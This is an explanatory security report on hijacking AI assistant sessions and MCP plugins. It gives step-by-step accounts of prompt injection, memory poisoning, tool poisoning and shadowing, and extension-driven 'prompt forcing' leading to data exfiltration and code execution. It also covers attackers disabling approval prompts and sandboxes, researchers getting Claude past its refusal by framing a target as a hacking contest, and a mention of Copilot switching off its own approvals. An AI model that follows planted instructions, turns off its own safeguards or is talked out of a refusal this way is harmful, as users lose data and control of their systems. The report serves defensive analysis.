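Until July 2026, an MCP server could give each host a session ID and use it to recognise later requests from that host. A version of MCP's guidance from earlier that summer describes two attacks that use these IDs. In one, the server treats the ID as proof of identity, so an attacker who obtains it can call tools as the victim. In the other, the attacker uses the ID to make the server send a response to the victim's host, where the model reads it.

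The second attack worked on oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP support to Oat++, a framework for building web applications in C++. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) traces the flaw to oatpp-mcp's use of the memory address where the server stored a session as that session's ID. Programs often reuse memory addresses after they free them, so the server would give the same ID to one visitor after another.

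An attacker opens and closes many sessions and records their IDs. When a victim later receives one of these IDs, the attacker sends the server requests with it, and the server sends the responses to the victim. The victim's host may accept only responses with the right event number, but many hosts count upwards, so the attacker can send requests with different low numbers until one matches.

JFrog demonstrated this with a Claude client and a test server that recommended Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package, and Claude presented the package the attacker had chosen instead of the real answer. A developer who installed a malicious package on this advice could end up running the attacker's code.

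The attacker gained some control over the session, but not the victim's account. This control is limited because the server still writes the response, so the attacker can choose the request but needs a tool that will return something harmful. They also need network access to a server that uses HTTP with Server-Sent Events (SSE), an older way of sending MCP messages. These conditions fit the medium score of 6.8 in JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025). An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, listed no exploitation on the day of publication.

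The advisory listed no mitigation at the time. Creating session IDs with a secure random generator is a simple fix for the cause, though, and web developers have done it for many years. JFrog recommends at least 128 bits of randomness, which makes the IDs infeasible to guess.

### Current MCP has no sessions

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), named 2026-07-28 after its release date, removes session IDs from the protocol. Each request now carries everything the server needs to understand it, so any copy of the server can answer. The main reason for the change was to make large services easier to run, but it also removes the ID that attackers could steal or guess.

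Some plugins still need to remember things between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The server can create an identifier for the cart, called a handle, and return it in a tool result. The model then includes the handle in later tool calls.

This puts the handle in the conversation, where the model can read it and injected instructions might leak it. The security company Backslash Security argues that handle hijacking will therefore replace session hijacking, and that anyone with the handle can gain access. That is true only if the server accepts the handle as proof of identity, which MCP forbids. The server should store each handle with the user ID from the verified token and reject it if another user presents it, so that a leaked handle is of little use to an outsider.

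But the protocol can't make developers write that check. Akamai, which sells internet security services, says the new revision ends session hijacking at the protocol level but leaves developers to build the security boundaries. A developer building a shopping cart could still make PluginLab's mistake of trusting an ID supplied by the browser.

Older servers will also remain in use for some time, because updating the specification doesn't change servers that are already installed. The SSE transport that oatpp-mcp used has been deprecated since March 2025, but deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog.

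### A stolen token that ran commands

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can read messages, use online accounts and run commands. Its central program, the gateway, accepts instructions from anyone who has the right token. The user manages the gateway through a control page in the browser, which stores that token.

In early 2026, the security company depthfirst found that a link could make the control page connect to a different gateway. The page accepted the new address without the user's confirmation and sent the stored token to it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8.

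Most users' gateways aren't reachable from the internet, so a stolen token alone would not get an attacker in. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) shows how the victim's browser can provide the way in:

1. The victim visits the attacker's web page. It opens the control page in the background with a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway.
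2. The control page connects to the attacker's server and sends it the token.
3. A script on the attacker's page opens a connection from the victim's browser to the gateway on the victim's own computer. Browsers leave it to the receiving program to reject this type of connection (a WebSocket) if it comes from the wrong site, and OpenClaw's gateway didn't check.
4. The script presents the token, turns off the approval requests for dangerous commands, and tells OpenClaw to run commands outside its isolated container.
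5. The script has OpenClaw run a command of the attacker's choice.

The model plays no part in this attack. OpenClaw's approval requests and container were meant to limit what a misled assistant could do, but an attacker with the token could switch them off, much as GitHub Copilot could switch off its own approvals. A token without administrative scopes would still have exposed the victim's messages, but the attacker could not have used it to remove the safeguards this way.

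OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on January 30, 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The control page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This closes the leak in step 2, as long as users don't approve an address they don't recognise. A gateway that rejected connections from unknown sites would also block step 3, even if the attacker had obtained a token another way.

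CISA's February 3 assessment, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), records that a working demonstration existed and that a successful attack gives total control, but it records no real attacks. For users who suspect their token has leaked, depthfirst recommends replacing it as well as updating OpenClaw, because the new confirmation can't protect a token that has already leaked.

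## How can an AI session be taken over without stealing a credential?

In session control, the attacker steers the assistant without ever having the user's token, so replacing the token, as one would after a leak, has no effect. The protections around the user's login aren't triggered either.

Suppose the developer with the failing build protects her mailbox with a strong password and a code from her phone. If a stranger tries to log in from another country, her mail provider may block the attempt or warn her. But if her assistant searches the mailbox on a stranger's instructions, the request looks like the ones the provider gets every day, because it comes through a connection she approved after passing the login checks herself.

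### A hidden channel between two ChatGPT accounts

On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research published a way for one ChatGPT account to send commands to another and get private data back. The researcher, Alexey Bukhteyev, did not need the victim's password or a token.

ChatGPT runs code in a container on OpenAI's servers. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other and had no direct access to the internet. But code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers download them through an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, a program that stores packages. Containers from different accounts shared this service.

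Artifactory can attach pieces of text or data, called properties, to a stored item. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that any container could write properties there and read those that other containers had written. If the data was too long for one property, the researchers split it up and reassembled it at the other end. The attack used these properties in both directions:

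1. The attacker gets a hidden instruction into the victim's conversation. A malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT could carry it, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026).
2. The attacker uses their own ChatGPT session to leave a command in Artifactory.
3. The victim asks ChatGPT an ordinary question. The hidden instruction makes ChatGPT look in Artifactory, where it finds the command.
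4. ChatGPT carries out the command with the access the victim has given it, and writes the result to Artifactory. It also answers the victim's question as usual.
5. The attacker's session reads the result.

In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session within one ordinary reply. OpenAI's check on web addresses would not have helped, because ChatGPT didn't need to open an outside address. The two-way channel also gave the attacker more control than hiding an instruction in an email, which requires deciding in advance what the assistant should look for. Here the attacker could read one result and then leave a new command.

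The attacker first had to get the instruction into the victim's conversation, and could then reach only what the victim had shared in the chat or connected to ChatGPT, such as a mailbox. Mynavi News reports that the reply carried a label reading "Talked to Gmail". The label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so an attentive user might have noticed the theft, but too late to prevent it.

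The attack relied on both a manipulated model and a conventional isolation flaw. The model followed instructions it should have ignored, and Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider". The data got out because containers that OpenAI meant to keep apart could write to the same place. TechRadar explains that the attack persuades the agent instead of abusing a vulnerability, but this leaves out the isolation flaw. The conventional fix for that flaw is to let containers download packages but not store anything that other accounts can access.

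OpenAI closed this path by shutting down the Artifactory service. It was the second hidden channel that Check Point had found in ChatGPT's containers within six months. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes the first, which led from the containers to the public internet. A single malicious prompt was enough to send the user's messages and uploaded files out through it, and an attacker could also use it to run commands inside the container. Neither repair changes how the model treats a planted instruction, so another forgotten channel could allow the same attack again.

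### Instructions that wait in the assistant's memory

An attacker who can write to the assistant's memory doesn't need to keep a channel open. Many assistants store facts about the user, such as a preferred programming language, and add them to the context of later conversations. If an attacker's instruction gets into that store, the model may read it long after the user has closed the page or document it came from.

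The attacker can get it there with a forged web request. In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX described such an attack on ChatGPT:

1. The victim is logged in to ChatGPT and clicks a link to the attacker's page.
2. The page makes the victim's browser send a request to ChatGPT (cross-site request forgery). The browser attaches the victim's login automatically.
3. ChatGPT accepts the request and stores the attacker's instructions in the victim's memory.
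4. The victim later asks ChatGPT for something unrelated, and the model follows the stored instructions.

In LayerX's example, the victim asked for a program, and ChatGPT added a line that downloaded code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT's memory is tied to the account, not the browser, so an entry planted on a home computer also takes effect when the victim uses the same account on a work computer.

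In the example, ChatGPT only wrote the script and the victim still had to run it, though LayerX describes this as remote code execution. An assistant that runs its own code on the user's computer would remove that step. LayerX told The Hacker News (*New ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, 2025) that, in its tests, ordinary prompts could trigger the planted instructions "without tripping meaningful safeguards". But in its own post, LayerX says that ChatGPT sometimes showed a mild warning or blocked the attempt.

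LayerX presents the attack as a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, although it affects ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX argues that Atlas users are logged in by default and have little protection against phishing. In LayerX's test, Atlas stopped six of 103 malicious pages, while Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%. The test measures how easily a user might land on a hostile page, not whether the forged request works, and LayerX withheld the details outsiders would need to check that. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its post mentions no fix.

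Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's 2026 paper on web flaws also describes a forged request against an assistant, but the scenario is constructed. LayerX's claim is stronger because it concerns a real product, even if nobody else has publicly confirmed it.

A document or web page can also poison the memory without a forged request. The United Nations University describes research in which a user asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a web page, and invisible instructions on the page made it write new entries into its own memory. The same researchers had Copilot extract whole emails from a linked account, including passwords that people had forwarded to themselves or colleagues. An attacker could use such passwords to go from controlling a session to taking over an account. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data* reports that text hidden in emails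 or documents turned ChatGPT's connections to Gmail, GitHub and Jira into a lasting means of spying. Tenable also found ways to extract private information from ChatGPT's memory of its users.

Memory weakens one of the better defences against injected text, which is to keep outside content out of tasks that use private data. Even if the developer read strangers' web pages in one conversation and worked on her company's code in another, a poisoned memory would carry a stranger's words from the first to the second.

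The two routes need different fixes. A forged request succeeds because the server accepts a change that another website started, so the server has to reject such requests. This wouldn't stop a poisoned page, which gets the assistant to write the entry through its normal memory function. The host could refuse to store anything while outside content is in the context, or show the user the exact entry and ask before saving it. Users can also review their stored memories and delete what they don't recognise, but an entry that reads like a harmless preference is easy to miss.

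### Assistants inside the browser

Some browsers now have an assistant that opens tabs, fills in forms and clicks buttons for the user. This gives an attacker more to control than a chat window does, because the user is already logged in to many websites. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity steered five such assistants with an email, a calendar invitation or a link, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, and the victim didn't have to click anything.

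Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that injected text can lead to stolen data in these browsers in the same way as in chat assistants. The security company adds that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security updates, so an attacker could use the assistant to open a page that exploits an old browser flaw.

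An attacker can also take over a session through a browser extension, a small program that a user adds to the browser, for example to block advertisements. Many extensions have permission to change the web pages the user visits, so a hostile one can enter instructions where the user's own words would go. The attacker then doesn't need to hide the instructions in an email and hope that the model follows them.

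Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant extension, accepts some messages from the website claude.ai. An earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed let other extensions use that website to give Claude any instruction. In May 2026, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine prepared tasks. Manifold Security then found that an extension could still start these tasks by simulating a button click (The Hacker News, *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads*, 2026). Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

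Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. The repair takes one line, shown here in JavaScript (it is an illustration, not Anthropic's code):

```javascript
button.addEventListener("click", (event) => {
  if (!event.isTrusted) return;
  openSidePanel(button.dataset.taskId);
});
```

Manifold demonstrated the false click, and The Hacker News confirmed the flaw by examining the extension's code. By default, Claude still asks for approval before it reads anything, so Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. If the user has chosen "Act without asking", the task runs silently and the rating rises to 9.6. Anthropic had not released a patch by July 14. Its earlier restriction still helped, because an attacker who can only start a prepared Gmail task can't tell Claude where to send the mail.

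### BragJack

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on Claude for Chrome and the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's browser Comet and Opera Neon. In all five, a model on the vendor's servers chooses actions and a component in the browser carries them out. The component accepts commands only from a web page that the vendor trusts, such as Gemini's website for Chrome's assistant.

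The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that Weizman's extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. With these, it inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there. The companies had protected the browser component from untrusted websites but not from an extension that could rewrite the trusted page.

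Comet trusted several of Perplexity's web addresses, including a test address with weaker protection than the main site. That address normally redirected visitors to the main site, but the extension blocked the redirect, inserted a script into the test page and gave the assistant a request. According to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA*, the assistant then summarised the five latest emails in a test account and sent the summary to another address.

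Edge's assistant has separate modes for thinking and acting. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) reports that Weizman bypassed this separation by inserting a prompt as the assistant switched modes, then restoring the assistant's ability to act.

BragJack's results varied by product. In Chrome, the extension sent the browser the commands that Gemini normally sends, without controlling the AI agent itself. This let it read local files, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome, it controlled the agent but couldn't read local files. In Comet, it could control the agent and read local files.

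How much an attacker gains by controlling the assistant also depends on what the extension could already do. An extension that can change every web page can already read the victim's mail when the victim opens it, so controlling the assistant adds most where it gives access to something new, such as files on the computer. An extension limited to one website gains much more, because it can use the assistant to visit other sites.

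Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection. A model trained to prioritise the user's words over text from emails and web pages will also prioritise a forced prompt, because it appears to come from the user. The browser component therefore has to establish where a command came from before acting on it, and an address that an extension can tamper with is weak evidence of the command's source.

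Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 (CVE-2026-0628, severity 8.8), and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on July 2 (CVE-2026-55945, severity 4.2). The other three have no CVE number, and the evidence for them is Forever Security's own account, although the company received bounties for all five, totaling $20,500.

All these attacks require a hostile extension in the victim's browser, and The Hacker News reports no real attacks. Attackers could plausibly get people to install one, though. Zagarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and had more than 260,000 users. Google's store had marked several as "Featured". A remote server controlled much of their behaviour, so their makers could change it after the store's review.

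### From a web page to a desktop computer

BragJack stayed within what the browser could do. With Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude program on a desktop computer, an extension could go further. Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, published on November 4, 2026, shows how control of claude.ai led to commands on the computer itself:

1. The victim has an extension that can control claude.ai, and uses Dispatch with a computer signed in to the same Claude account.
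2. The extension opens Dispatch in the victim's logged-in session and sends the desktop assistant a request to install a software package.
3. Claude doesn't install the unfamiliar package at once. The extension replies as the user and says that the package is fine.
4. The extension clicks the "Allow" buttons on the web page.
5. Claude installs the package, which runs a program on the computer. In the demonstration, it opened the calculator.

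Weizman wrote the four prompts by hand in advance, and the extension clicked the buttons automatically. The attack needed no browser flaw. Each part did what its permissions allowed, but Dispatch treated a message from a logged-in web page as proof that the user had sent it.

The approval buttons failed because they were on the page that the attacker controlled. By default in Claude for Chrome, by contrast, the forged click opened a task but the user still had to approve it. As with Zapier's ChatGPT plugin, the confirmation has to be one that the attacker can't give, so Dispatch should show it on the desktop computer, where a browser extension can't reach it. That would be less convenient for someone sending work from a phone, since Dispatch is meant to be used away from the computer.

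The command can run on a different computer from the one with the extension. In Weizman's worst case, an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop and has a hostile extension in their browser at home. The attacker could then reach company code and cloud credentials through a browser that the company doesn't manage. This follows from how Dispatch connects devices, but the published demonstration only opens a calculator and doesn't include a break-in at a company.

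Weizman reported the flaw on May 14, and Anthropic accepted it as valid. Anthropic announced that it would retire Dispatch instead of fixing the flaw, with a target of the end of October. Weizman's post came out after that target date but still describes the retirement as under way. Lyons reports in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that Anthropic had done nothing to fix the flaw.

Retiring Dispatch may not be enough to stop this attack. Weizman writes that it also works through Claude Code's Remote Control feature and through Cowork sessions, and promises details in a later post. Until those details are out, there is less evidence for this claim than for the Dispatch attack, and Forever Security sells protection against attacks of this kind. Still, the attack is plausible against any feature that lets a web page direct a program on the user's computer. In Cowork, Claude's isolated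 virtual machine might limit the damage.

| Case | Entry point | What the victim does | How long it can last | What the researchers reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's shared package service | Prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | Brings the instruction into a chat, then asks a question | One reply in the demonstration | Email data from Gmail | OpenAI shut down the service |
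| ChatGPT's memory | Forged web request | Clicks a link while logged in, later asks for code | Until someone deletes the entry, on all devices | Hostile code in a script | LayerX reports no fix |
| Claude for Chrome | Extension with access to claude.ai | Installs the extension; approves the task, unless approvals are off | While the extension is installed | A Gmail task ready to run | No patch by July 14, 2026 |
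| BragJack, Chrome | Extension | Installs the extension | While the extension is installed | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone | Google fixed it in January 2026 |
| BragJack, Comet | Extension | Installs the extension | While the extension is installed | Email, local files, browsing history | Bounty of $7,000; no CVE |
| BragJack, Edge | Extension | Installs the extension | While the extension is installed | Control of the assistant | Microsoft fixed it in July 2026 |
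| BragJack, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome | Extension | Installs the extension | While the extension is installed | Control of the assistant | Bounties of $900 and $600; no CVE |
| ThisBash | Extension with control of claude.ai | Installs the extension and uses Dispatch | While both are in place | A program on a desktop computer | Anthropic is retiring Dispatch |

If the developer suspected one of these attacks, changing her password would achieve little, though it might interrupt a hostile extension until she logged in again. She would have to work out which attack it was, then remove the extension, delete the poisoned memory or abandon the conversation that holds the hidden instruction. Her mail provider's login history would not help her identify the cause, because every login in it would be her own.

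## How far does one compromised plugin reach across connected tools?

A planted instruction can only do what the assistant's tools allow, but most assistants have many tools that share one context. The developer with the failing build may have protected her mail, code and laptop separately, but text from all three ends up together in the assistant's context.

### Counting the paths

Suppose an assistant has ten tools. One plugin often provides several; the developer's mail plugin, for example, has one for searching and another for sending. Text from any tool can influence a call to any of the other nine, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. Order matters because a web page that triggers an email poses a different risk from an email that triggers a visit to a web page.

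Most of these pairs are harmless. An attacker needs one tool that brings in outside text and another that can do damage. Suppose three of the ten tools read content that outsiders can write, by searching mail, opening web pages and reading bug reports. Four others can do damage by sending mail, editing files, sharing documents and running commands. That leaves 3 × 4 = 12 paths to check. Another reading tool would add four paths and another tool of the second kind would add three, so a tool that looks harmless by itself can add several new risks.

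The count of twelve applies if the tools are trustworthy and only the content is malicious. If a plugin's maker may also be malicious, any tool, even a calculator, can be a source of instructions. Each of the six tools that don't act could then influence the four that do, and each of those four could influence the other three. This gives 6 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 36 paths. Counting pairs also leaves out attacks that need three or more calls in a row.

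### A hostile plugin among honest ones

Researchers described attacks between plugins before MCP existed. *LLM Platform Security* (2023), by Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner, sorted possible attacks in OpenAI's first plugin store into those between plugins and users, between plugins and the platform, and between one plugin and another. In the last group, a plugin might capture requests meant for a competitor or every request on some topic, or influence what the model sends to another plugin.

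The researchers then searched the store and found plugins that showed how such attacks could happen, including some that asked users for login details to their own servers. These plugins were evidence of risk, but they didn't prove that anyone had attacked users. The store closed in 2024, but a plugin can still influence what the model sends to another plugin.

A compromised plugin can most easily reach other connected tools through its description, which the model reads but users rarely see in full. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) called attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions "tool poisoning". It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those affected.

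In tool shadowing, one plugin's description changes how the model uses another plugin. Suppose the developer adds a hostile calendar plugin. Its description might include the claim that reminders work only if the assistant also sends a copy of every email to a certain address. She doesn't have to open the calendar, because the description is already in the context when she asks the assistant to reply to a colleague. The mail plugin then sends an ordinary message with her credential. The mail plugin's code is unchanged, and its request to the mail service would look normal.

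MCP's separation between servers doesn't prevent this, because the model itself passes the data along.

Invariant Labs tested an assistant connected to a trusted WhatsApp plugin and a second plugin that the attacker controlled. The second plugin first offered a harmless tool, then, once the user had approved it, replaced it with one that manipulated the assistant's use of WhatsApp. Even a user who had read the original description carefully would have missed the attack. A host can make this harder by storing the approved description and asking for approval again whenever it changes, although the user still has to recognise a bad description.

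Willison argues that combining untrusted input with tools that can take actions effectively lets attackers make those tools do whatever they want. This slightly overstates the risk, because the model sometimes ignores planted instructions and each tool has its own limits. It is still a sensible assumption when choosing which plugins to connect, because nobody can predict which instructions the model will ignore.

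### How often do cross-tool attacks work?

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured a less obvious version of this attack. They presented their hostile tools as a way to help with another tool's work, for example by preparing its input or checking its results, and gave the model no strange instructions.

One of the researchers' targets was a YouTube search tool that needs its input in an unusual format. They wrote a second tool, described as producing this format, so the assistant called it just before each search. The second tool did produce the format, but it could also replace the search terms. If a user searched for a certain politician, it could change the search to scandals about that politician.

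Another hostile tool stole users' addresses. Its stated purpose was to check the location in a request for the nearest airport, but its input description also called for the user's current address. If the address was anywhere in the assistant's context, the assistant supplied it.

The researchers automated these attacks with a program called Chord, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a hostile tool for each target. They had collected 281 tools from LangChain and a similar framework, LlamaIndex, but could set up and run only 66. Chord first tried to make the assistant call the hostile tool just before or just after each of these 66, with at least five attempts for each position. It then tested only the tools it had hijacked in this way, to see whether the hostile tool could also steal or falsify their data:

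- For 50 of the 66 tools (75%), the assistant called the hostile tool just before or after the target at least once.
- For 48 (72%), the hostile tool obtained data that belonged to the target's task.
- For 45 (68%), it changed the target's input or result.

The paper's introduction describes the last two percentages as shares of the 50 hijacked tools, but judging by the counts, they are shares of all 66.

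A tool counted as vulnerable if one attempt in five succeeded, so these figures are higher than an attacker's chance on any single try. Li and colleagues also report average success rates for ten of the tools they had already hijacked. When the hostile tool ran first, it obtained data in 49% of attempts and changed the result in 18%. When it ran second, the rates were 46% and 41%. Even an 18% success rate matters for an assistant that does the same task every day.

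The experiment started with the hostile tool already installed, so it doesn't show how often people install one. The results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models may behave differently, though not necessarily more safely. Li and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were usually more prone to the attack, because they were better at inferring why the extra tool might be useful.

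They also tried four earlier defences, and none made a clear difference. Defences against prompt injection look for instructions where there should be only data, but these tools mostly returned data in the expected form, some of it false. The attacks stole and falsified information but didn't run code on anyone's machine.

### Two official plugins that ran code together

The security company Cyata achieved code execution by combining two plugins that Anthropic maintained as reference examples for MCP. One gives an assistant access to Git, which most developers use to record changes to their files. The other, the Filesystem server, reads and writes files.

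The Git server had three flaws:

| CVE | Cause | Effect by itself | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | A tool could create a Git repository in any folder | The assistant could then read that folder's files through Git | Anthropic removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server ignored a setting that limited it to one repository | Access to other repositories on the machine | A path check in version 2025.12.18 |
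| CVE-2025-68144 | Two tools passed their arguments to Git unchecked | An argument that Git read as an option could overwrite a file | Argument checks in version 2025.12.17 |

The last flaw shows why the earlier AWS example rejected bucket names that begin with a hyphen. *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that Git treated arguments with a leading hyphen as options. The repaired server rejects them and checks that each argument refers to something in the repository.

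An attacker could use these flaws by planting text in anything the assistant reads, such as a project's introduction page or a bug report. With the Git server alone, the attacker could damage files or bring private files into the context, but could not run a program. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes how the second plugin supplied the missing step:

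1. The planted text makes the assistant use the Git server to create a repository in a folder where it can also write files.
2. The assistant uses the Filesystem server to change the new repository's settings. The new settings define a filter, which is a command that Git runs on certain files when someone prepares them for saving.
3. The assistant writes a script containing the attacker's commands, and a file to which the filter applies.
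4. The assistant asks the Git server to add that file. Git runs the filter, and the filter runs the script.

Cyata's researchers had first tried Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments. These failed because a hook needs permission to run as a program, which the Filesystem server couldn't grant. Filters don't need that permission because Git passes their commands to a shell.

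The Filesystem server worked as intended. Writing a text file is normally much less dangerous than running a command, but some text files determine which commands another program runs. GitHub Copilot's settings file caused the same problem within a single product. Here, one plugin wrote a file belonging to another plugin's program, so a reviewer who tested the Filesystem server alone would have found nothing wrong.

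The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker could chain all three flaws and run code by triggering the tool that creates a repository. According to Cyata's more precise account, the code runs when Git adds the file, and the attack doesn't use the flaw that overwrites files. It relies on the tool that creates repositories and, if the user had limited the server to one repository, probably also on the missing path check.

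Cyata claims that the flaws, unlike earlier findings, worked in any configuration. This is true for reading and damaging files, but running code required a second way to write files. Many code editors provided one by letting their assistants write files even without the Filesystem server.

All three flaws are rated medium severity under CVSS 4.0, but an attacker could combine one of them with a common second plugin to run code. A company that fixes only high and critical flaws might have left this one unfixed. The score describes a flaw in one product, and the person assigning it can't know what else each user has connected.

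The response to Cyata's report suggests that Anthropic had the same difficulty. Cyata reported the path problems on June 24, 2025. The next day, the report was marked as informative, a label for findings that don't need a fix. On July 6, Cyata sent a second report that included code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month, accepted the report in September and published the three CVE numbers in December.

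According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), Anthropic removed the tool for creating repositories because the server is meant to work only on existing ones. This is a good fix, but Git filters still work the same way, so a similar attack may be possible if another plugin can write to an existing repository's settings. The file-writing plugin therefore also needs to refuse changes to Git's hidden settings folder. Cyata, which sells software for controlling AI agents, advises users to update the Git server and check which servers run together.

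### From a forum to OpenAI's source code

The path can also begin outside the assistant. In July 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron started with an image upload on OpenAI's public help forum and reached one of the company's private code repositories in less than 72 hours. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) and press reports from September describe these steps:

1. The researchers upload a specially made image to the forum, which runs on software called Discourse. Discourse passes the image to an outdated copy of libheif, a library that decodes the HEIF image format.
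2. The image makes libheif write beyond the memory set aside for it. This lets the researchers run their own code on the forum's server.
3. On the server, they find tokens that belong to people who signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. ChatGPT accepts these tokens too.
4. They use this access to take over the ChatGPT account of an OpenAI employee. The employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's GitHub account.
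5. They ask Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's main private repository, and Codex does so.

The developers of the image library libheif had changed the faulty code a year earlier but hadn't labelled the change as a security fix. Debian, the operating system the forum software ran on, therefore still shipped the vulnerable version. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, with a severity score of 8.8.

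Press coverage focused on Anthropic's Claude, which helped the researchers find the outdated library and wrote the code that exploited it. Claude Opus 4.8 could write a working exploit only with a standard memory protection switched off. Claude Opus 5 was released on the evening of July 24, and by the next morning it had produced an exploit that worked with the protection on. The model refused to attack remote systems, so the researchers made their own test server look like part of a hacking contest. Claude's help made the first two steps faster, but it doesn't explain how a forum led to private source code.

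### Who was responsible for the tokens?

Accounts of the token step differ. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* blames the forum's login system, which supposedly failed to keep forum sessions separate from OpenAI's other services. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, blames the sign-in system that OpenAI's staff use for internal systems, and dates the events to June.

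Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that the tokens on the forum server also worked on ChatGPT, which surprised the researchers. It quotes OpenAI as saying it "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and cancelled the affected ones. OpenAI's statement is the best evidence about the cause because it describes what the company changed. A help forum token should only identify its owner on that forum. In terms of the OAuth checks described earlier, these tokens' scopes were too broad, and perhaps their audience was too.

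Hacktron's account supports this. Hacktron says that breaking into any other service with the same OpenAI sign-in would have given the same access, so the main fault can't have been in the forum software. It also says that any user who logged in to the forum was at risk, which makes a flaw limited to staff accounts unlikely.

### Which steps depended on the connector?

| Step | Kind of weakness | What would have stopped it |
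|---|---|---|
| Image to code on the forum server | Classic software flaw | An updated library; an isolated image processor would have limited the damage |
| Forum token to ChatGPT account | Classic sign-in flaw | A token valid only for the forum |
| ChatGPT account to GitHub | The connector, working as intended | No standing connection, or a fresh login before Codex uses it |
| GitHub access to pull request | The connector, working as intended | Read-only access for Codex |

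The first two steps could have happened to any website with a shared login. Even without plugins, the researchers could have read the employee's conversations with ChatGPT. The connector extended the break-in to GitHub, a different company's service. The researchers didn't need the employee's GitHub password or a GitHub token, because Codex already had access and followed instructions from whoever controlled the ChatGPT account.

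The tokens gave access to ChatGPT and Codex, and Codex's own connection gave access to GitHub. Mint's statement that the tokens could also be used to access GitHub obscures this intermediate step. The case therefore combines account takeover at OpenAI with session control at GitHub, where a pull request would have appeared to come from an employee's usual coding assistant.

The attacker also did not have to mislead the model. Codex received the request from a logged-in account, so training a model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages would not have helped. An approval box inside ChatGPT would not have helped either, because the attacker could have clicked it, as in the ThisBash attack.

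The pull request proposed adding Hacktron's name and a link to a documentation file, and OpenAI didn't accept it. Hacktron says it opened the pull request without looking at internal code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. These statements don't quite match, but Codex may have read some of that information while preparing the pull request. Mint's sources say the repository holds important research secrets but probably not the models themselves.

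The researchers stopped there, so nobody knows how much further they could have gone. The same employee or others might have connected Slack or email, both of which Hacktron lists among the services people link to ChatGPT and Codex. Reaching those services is plausible, but Hacktron didn't demonstrate it.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after the report and paid Hacktron $6,500. The payment covered only the sign-in flaw, because OpenAI's reward programme excluded tests on the forum. Discourse fixed the image flaw and began running its image processor in isolation. Neither fix changed what Codex is allowed to do on GitHub, so someone with a stolen ChatGPT login could still open the same connection.

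A pull request can do damage even if nobody accepts it, because many companies run their tests automatically on each proposed change. If an attacker asked Codex to edit a test instead of a documentation file, the company's test server might run the attacker's code before any employee reviewed it.

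## How common are these flaws, and are they being exploited?

The break-in at OpenAI, like most of the attacks so far, shows what went wrong in one company's products, not how many plugins have flaws or how often attackers exploit those flaws. Researchers have tested hundreds of plugin servers and read thousands of vulnerability records, so the evidence on the number of flaws is fairly good. There is much less public evidence of attacks on real victims.

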